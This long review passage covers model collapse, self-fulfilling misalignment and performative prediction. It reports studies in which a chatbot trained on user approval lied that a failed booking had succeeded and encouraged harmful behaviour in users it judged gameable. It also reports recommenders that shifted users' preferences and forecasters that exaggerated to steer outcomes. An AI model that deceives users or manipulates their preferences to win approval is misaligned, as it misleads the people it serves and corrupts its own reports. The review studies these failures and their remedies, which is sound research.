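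Fresh real data may not keep a model stable if there is too little of it. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a generator whose training data were 10% fresh real samples in each round gradually drifted away from the real distribution. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that whether recursive training leads to collapse depends on how good the first model was, how much real data developers keep and how the amount of data grows.

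Whether another developer's model is a safe source of training data depends on where its own data came from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model trained only on synthetic data can remain stable if its source gets information only from stable sources. It collapses if errors from a group of models with no stable source can reach it, even through several other models. A developer therefore can't judge the risk of collapse just by counting the synthetic documents in its own data.

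People also shift the training data when they choose which outputs to publish, and larger samples don't remove this shift. Suppose a model writes half its texts in a lively style and half in a plain one. Users always ask for two drafts and publish a lively one if they get it, so 75% of the published texts are lively. If the next model learns only from these, 94% of the texts published in the next round are lively, and the plain style soon almost disappears. If half of the training data are human texts, evenly split between the styles, the model's lively share settles at about 71%, so the human data limit the shift but don't reverse it.

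This example assumes that users' tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets the model's output change what people prefer, which then changes what they select for the next model. It also cites work showing that when several models learn from one another's output, their interaction can weaken or reverse the effect of even well-meant selection.

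### When human writing changes too

Most of these results assume that human text is a fixed source, but people who read and use a model's output may start to write differently, or write less. This could affect many people. OpenAI (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

Yakura and colleagues report that words ChatGPT overuses have been appearing in people's speech. Speech is better evidence of imitation than writing, because ChatGPT may have written the text. But a speaker may be reading a script that ChatGPT wrote or edited, and some of the words may have been spreading before its release. The evidence of imitation would be stronger if the rise in their use were sudden, limited to these words, and found in unscripted conversation rather than formal talks.

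When people adopt a model's habits, even a small change can stop new human text from returning later models to the original human usage. In the earlier example, humans used a word in 1% of documents and the model used it in 3%. Suppose that in each round, people move a fifth of the way towards the model's usage, and the next model learns from equal amounts of new human and synthetic text. Human and model usage then both settle at about 1.67%, which makes the word two thirds more common in human writing than it was at the start. A test on current human text would find no error because the final model matches it exactly, but an archive of older text would still show the original rate.

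Models can also reduce the supply of human text. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied the fall in posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Programmers may now be asking ChatGPT instead, where neither the question nor the answer becomes public. The fall could also be due to changes in the site's rules, a slowdown in the software industry or a decline that had already begun. Comparing Stack Overflow with forums where ChatGPT was less available or less useful helps test for an industry-wide slowdown, which should affect those forums too, but a problem specific to Stack Overflow would still be hard to rule out.

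The loss is in new material, since old posts remain available. This differs from the simplest examples of collapse, which are caused by replacing data, but old posts can't help with an error in software that didn't exist when people wrote them. Companies that run chatbots may still have their users' questions, and Shumailov and colleagues expect data on genuine human interactions to become more valuable, but other developers and the public can't use these private conversations.

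### Does text about misaligned AI make models misaligned?

Training text also contains predictions about AI systems. Novels, news articles and research papers describe systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, so when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant, it may reproduce the behaviour described in that text. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions of the people a system is meant to serve.

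In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by training four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of mostly general text. The training data differed in what it included about AI. One model learned from ordinary data, and another from data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

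The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Of these, 2,671 were drawn from articles and similar sources, and the researchers wrote synthetic documents about situations like the ones in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any training as an assistant.

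| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The strongest result came from adding examples of aligned behaviour, which reduced misaligned choices by more than 30 percentage points even in the textbook scenarios, so the model hadn't just memorised answers to particular situations. Adding examples of misaligned behaviour raised the rate by only 6 points in the matching scenarios and not at all in the others. The model trained on filtered data gives better evidence that ordinary text about AI contributes to misaligned choices. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as negative stories, so the effect can't be attributed to the stories alone.

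Developers normally train a model further to act as a helpful assistant. After this training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Outside this main comparison, they found that adding text about misalignment late in training could make the finished assistant worse.

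The tests asked the models to choose between two descriptions instead of carrying out a task, so these percentages don't measure how often an AI system would cause harm. Random answers would give 50%, so the rates of 45% and 51% could partly reflect a small model's lack of a clear preference. Each model was trained only once, and the reported error bars cover different wordings of the prompts, not differences between training runs. The models were also far smaller than leading commercial ones.

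The experiment also tests only half of a performative loop. It shows that text about AI can affect a model. In the full loop, a deployed model's behaviour would change what people write about AI, which would in turn affect the next model.

### What a test before release can detect

A developer can test a finished model for some of these effects. Scores on rare topics and uncommon dialects can reveal a loss of variety that an average over all text would hide. Scenario questions can show how often the model chooses misaligned options, but finding out whether its training data caused those choices requires training a second model on different data. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing time on a high-end chip.

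Testing a single model before release cannot show whether people will adopt words it uses unusually often, stop posting answers or select one style for publication. It also cannot show what other developers will do with the model's output. A developer can train a trial successor on the model's text, but has to guess how much of that text will reach the web, which drafts people will choose and how human writing will change.

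Text archived before the release gives developers a baseline that the new model can't have influenced. In the example of the spreading word, this baseline would reveal the rise from 1% to 1.67%, which developers couldn't detect from current human text alone, but it wouldn't show whether the model caused the rise.

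## Does a predictor have an incentive to steer what it predicts?

The exaggerated forecasts in the coin example lowered the bank's loss by changing who repaid. That doesn't mean a real predictor would learn to do this, or would do it on purpose. The worry about steering combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that a model that steers outcomes would score better than an honest one. A researcher can test this by comparing each model's loss on the data that results from deploying it. The test doesn't depend on how the models were developed.

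A stronger claim is that training would produce a model that steers what it predicts. This depends on what the training procedure rewards, so the evidence has to come from analysing the procedure, or from running it in a setting where steering improves the model's score.

The strongest claim is that the model would pursue steering as a goal, choosing predictions because of their effects. A good score obtained by steering doesn't prove this, because a model following a fixed pattern could get the same score. The evidence would be stronger if the model kept influencing outcomes in unfamiliar situations and switched to another method when its usual one stopped working.

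Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive being present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way, which does not imply that it has a goal.

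### What training rewards

Ordinary training on a fixed data set does not directly reward a model for steering outcomes. The developer scores all candidate models on the same recorded outcomes, which their predictions cannot change.

Training that continues after deployment can also avoid creating an incentive to steer. Plain retraining and repeated gradient descent both treat the latest outcomes as given, so they ignore the forecast's effect on them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) explains that under suitable conditions such training leads to an honest forecast, one that matches the probability it brings about. If several forecasts would each come true, which one training reaches depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting point, not on which would score best.

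Choosing between models by how well they performed in use creates a reward for steering. Suppose a video platform runs two recommenders for a year. One doesn't change viewers' tastes and predicts 60% of their clicks, while the other narrows their tastes and predicts 70%. If the company keeps the more accurate one, it selects for steering, even if nothing in either model's training rewarded it. An automatic search for the best training settings can also select for steering if it compares scores accumulated over many rounds.

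Reinforcement learning tries different outputs and makes the ones followed by high rewards more likely. It reinforces an output just as much when the reward came from changing a person as when it came from being right. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore expect a forecaster trained this way to approach the best-scoring forecast instead of the honest one.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds two hypothetical ways a model could come to steer outcomes without being rewarded for it during training. A model might internally compare possible predictions by the score it expects from each. Or a model trained only on historical data might generalise badly and start to steer once its predictions have effects.

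### Tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments in which a learner can improve its performance by changing its own future data. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round, both with a mean of zero, and its loss is squared error. The best predictions for any single round are 0 and 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no random variation in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 and 0 then has an expected loss of 2 per round, and one that always predicts 0 and slightly more than 0.5 has an expected loss of about 1.25.

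Gradient descent passed this test. It pulls the second prediction towards 0 because that lowers the current loss, while a higher prediction helps only in the next round. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as learning step size. With large populations, the learners often failed the test. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 had easier data by the end of the interval, so the procedure copied it.

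The steering learner in this test consists of only two numbers and has no representation of its own effects. Training can therefore produce a model that steers even though steering is not its goal.

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
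| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward but subtracts a full point from the next round's. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation corresponds to steering, because its only benefit is to improve the learner's later situation.

Simple learners defected, but selection again made cooperation common, especially with large populations and short intervals. Replacing the selection step with a reinforcement learner also made cooperation common when the learner added up rewards over several rounds, but not when it counted only one.

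A longer view isn't the only cause of steering, so a developer can't rule it out just by telling a learner to ignore the future. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each move, failed in three of five runs with no selection at all, and cooperated in about 80% to 90% of rounds. This learner usually repeats its last move, so its estimates mostly come from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. This can make cooperation look about as good as defection.

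The researchers proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner improves its environment, the next learner placed there gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in the selection. Context swapping brought steering close to the level seen without selection in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and the shortest interval.

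Context swapping did not work well in their third environment, a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who see articles they don't care about use the service less. Selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection changed readers' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so it shows how a training method can amplify a shift but not how easily real readers change.

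### Scoring forecasts that have effects

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a number that depends on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities always maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. Negative squared error is strictly proper. For an event with probability q, a forecast of p has an expected squared error of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², the same two parts as in the coin example. If q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the second part, by reporting q. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most research on scoring rules assumes that forecasts have no effect, and John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

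When q depends on p, the forecaster can also gain by making the event less uncertain. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers react to the forecast p, so the actual chance becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts are honest, because each comes true when published. With squared error, none of them scores best:

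| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a bank run is certain. This forecast slightly overstates the probability of a run, and it nearly guarantees the collapse of a bank that would probably have survived a forecast of 10%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where people react only mildly to the forecast and only one honest forecast exists, but another forecast scores higher. They also show that if the response is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. A small change to an honest forecast barely reduces its accuracy, so the honest forecast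 can score best only if the change also gains nothing from steering the outcome, which happens only by coincidence.

The error does have a limit. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, the best-scoring forecast p differs from the actual probability by at most

s × |p − 1/2|

where s is the most the actual probability can move per unit of change in the forecast. In the coin example, s is 0.25 and the optimal model forecasts 0.9, so the limit is 0.1, exactly the amount by which it exaggerates. If s is only 0.02, the error can never exceed one percentage point.

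For yes-or-no events, other scoring rules can make the error as small as desired if the designer knows a limit on s. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee must penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, which they compare to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

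In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10. A forecast that overstates one outcome by 7 percentage points and understates another by 7 is about that far off. Real audiences may react more or less strongly than the simulated ones.

A limit on error is also not a limit on steering, since the bank-run forecasts of 10% and 90% are both perfectly accurate.

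### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Much of the work on removing the incentive concerns oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle. With a small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of zero. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when its answer has no readers to influence, so its best answer is the expected outcome if nobody sees that answer.

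A test of the design used 26 invented companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the oracle learns to answer 6. Publishing that answer raises the profit to 7.8. During training, the error on hidden answers fell to zero, but the error on published answers did not.

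This is the main objection to the design, because the oracle accurately describes a world that its readers don't live in. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company, but the oracle has no incentive to give it. The limitation can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that a useful forecast of a future risk should keep itself from coming true, and a counterfactual oracle reports what would happen if nobody heeded the warning.

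The design also has practical drawbacks. If an institution hides one answer in a hundred, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training cases, and it can't use the hidden answers. It also can't replace a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the original oracle's best answer would then take into account how people respond to the second oracle's answer, and a prediction would again influence the outcome.

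### Asking about each possible action

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss using AI systems as pure predictors that are given a condition and asked what would follow from it. One danger they describe is a model that treats the text it is continuing as its own output. Almost any continuation is then a correct prediction, because the model is predicting what it will itself write. They consider it a more serious safety problem if a predictor starts to model the consequences of its predictions.

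Conditional predictions can remove some of those consequences. If a forecast affects the world only through the action its reader takes, the reader can ask for a separate forecast for each action, and none of these forecasts can change the outcome it describes. Any ordinary scoring rule also works for these forecasts, according to the 2025 paper on conditional forecasts.

But the forecasts still influence which action the reader chooses. Hudson explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), retold here with a company choosing between two projects. One succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports both chances honestly, the company picks the better project, and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better project has only a 20% chance, the company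 picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Nobody finds out that the claim was false, because the company never tries the better project.

The company could occasionally choose projects at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. But it would have to be willing to carry out even terrible projects.

### Making predictors compete

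Hudson proposes asking at least two predictors and scoring each by how much better it did than the others. An easily predicted outcome raises every predictor's accuracy, so it no longer gives any of them an advantage. For each project, the company believes the most favourable forecast it receives.

Suppose one predictor again claims that the better project has a 20% chance, while its competitor honestly says 50%. The company believes the 50% forecast and picks that project. The honest predictor's expected score is 0.22 and the other's is −0.22. If both are honest, each expects zero whichever project the company picks, so neither gains by influencing the choice. Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the company picks the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum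 rules like this one can guarantee that, so such a rule is unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities. Real predictors have different information and make mistakes, and Hudson leaves the theory for that case to future work. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts can still influence what they order there. A newspaper would find it even harder to list everything its readers might do after reading about a bank.

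Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, designed so that ordinary training rewarded predictors for influencing the choice. Under ordinary training, forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also reduced steering in predictors that had already learned it.

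Another option is to check for manipulation directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. An institution that relies on audits needs to know what its forecasts changed, which ordinary records often don't show.

### Systems trained on people's reactions

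The theory predicts a reward for steering when a system learns from how people react to it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared three recommenders in a simulation. One maximised immediate engagement, another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period, and the third did the same with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected to be easier to satisfy, and some preferences made users' choices more predictable.

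The researchers scored each recommender's items by the users' current preferences, by their initial ones, and by those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
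| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so that they liked what it offered. Judged by their original preferences, users would have got almost nothing out of it. The penalty prevented most of this change but reduced engagement somewhat. The short-term recommender also shifted preferences, though less, so removing the reward for long-term influence does not stop a recommender from changing what users prefer.

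Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where reinforcement learning would respond to this incentive, and they warn that real settings may differ. Their results show that training can find a steering policy when one is available, but not how often one is available on real platforms.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error tended to disapprove.

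In conversations about personal problems, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that they approved of harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, so a developer relying on average scores would have missed the problem.

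The remedies tested were only partly effective. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot still manipulated users. It stopped claiming false successes and began to discourage users from making the trip.

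This experiment is a warning about training on approval more than about forecasting, because the models' task was to please users, not to predict. Its rates also can't be applied to current chatbots, because it used 2024 models that are much weaker than today's, and other language models played the users. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right.

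It is harder to determine whether any of these models had manipulation as a goal. Williams and colleagues let one model write out its reasoning before answering. The model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, often while planning to deceive that user, and in rare cases it gave openly harmful motives. This would be evidence of intent if written reasoning reflected how a model arrives at its answer, but it may not, and the researchers don't draw a firm conclusion from it. The behaviour also carried over to kinds of conversation outside the model's training. Either a goal or a general habit of telling people what they want to hear would explain this.
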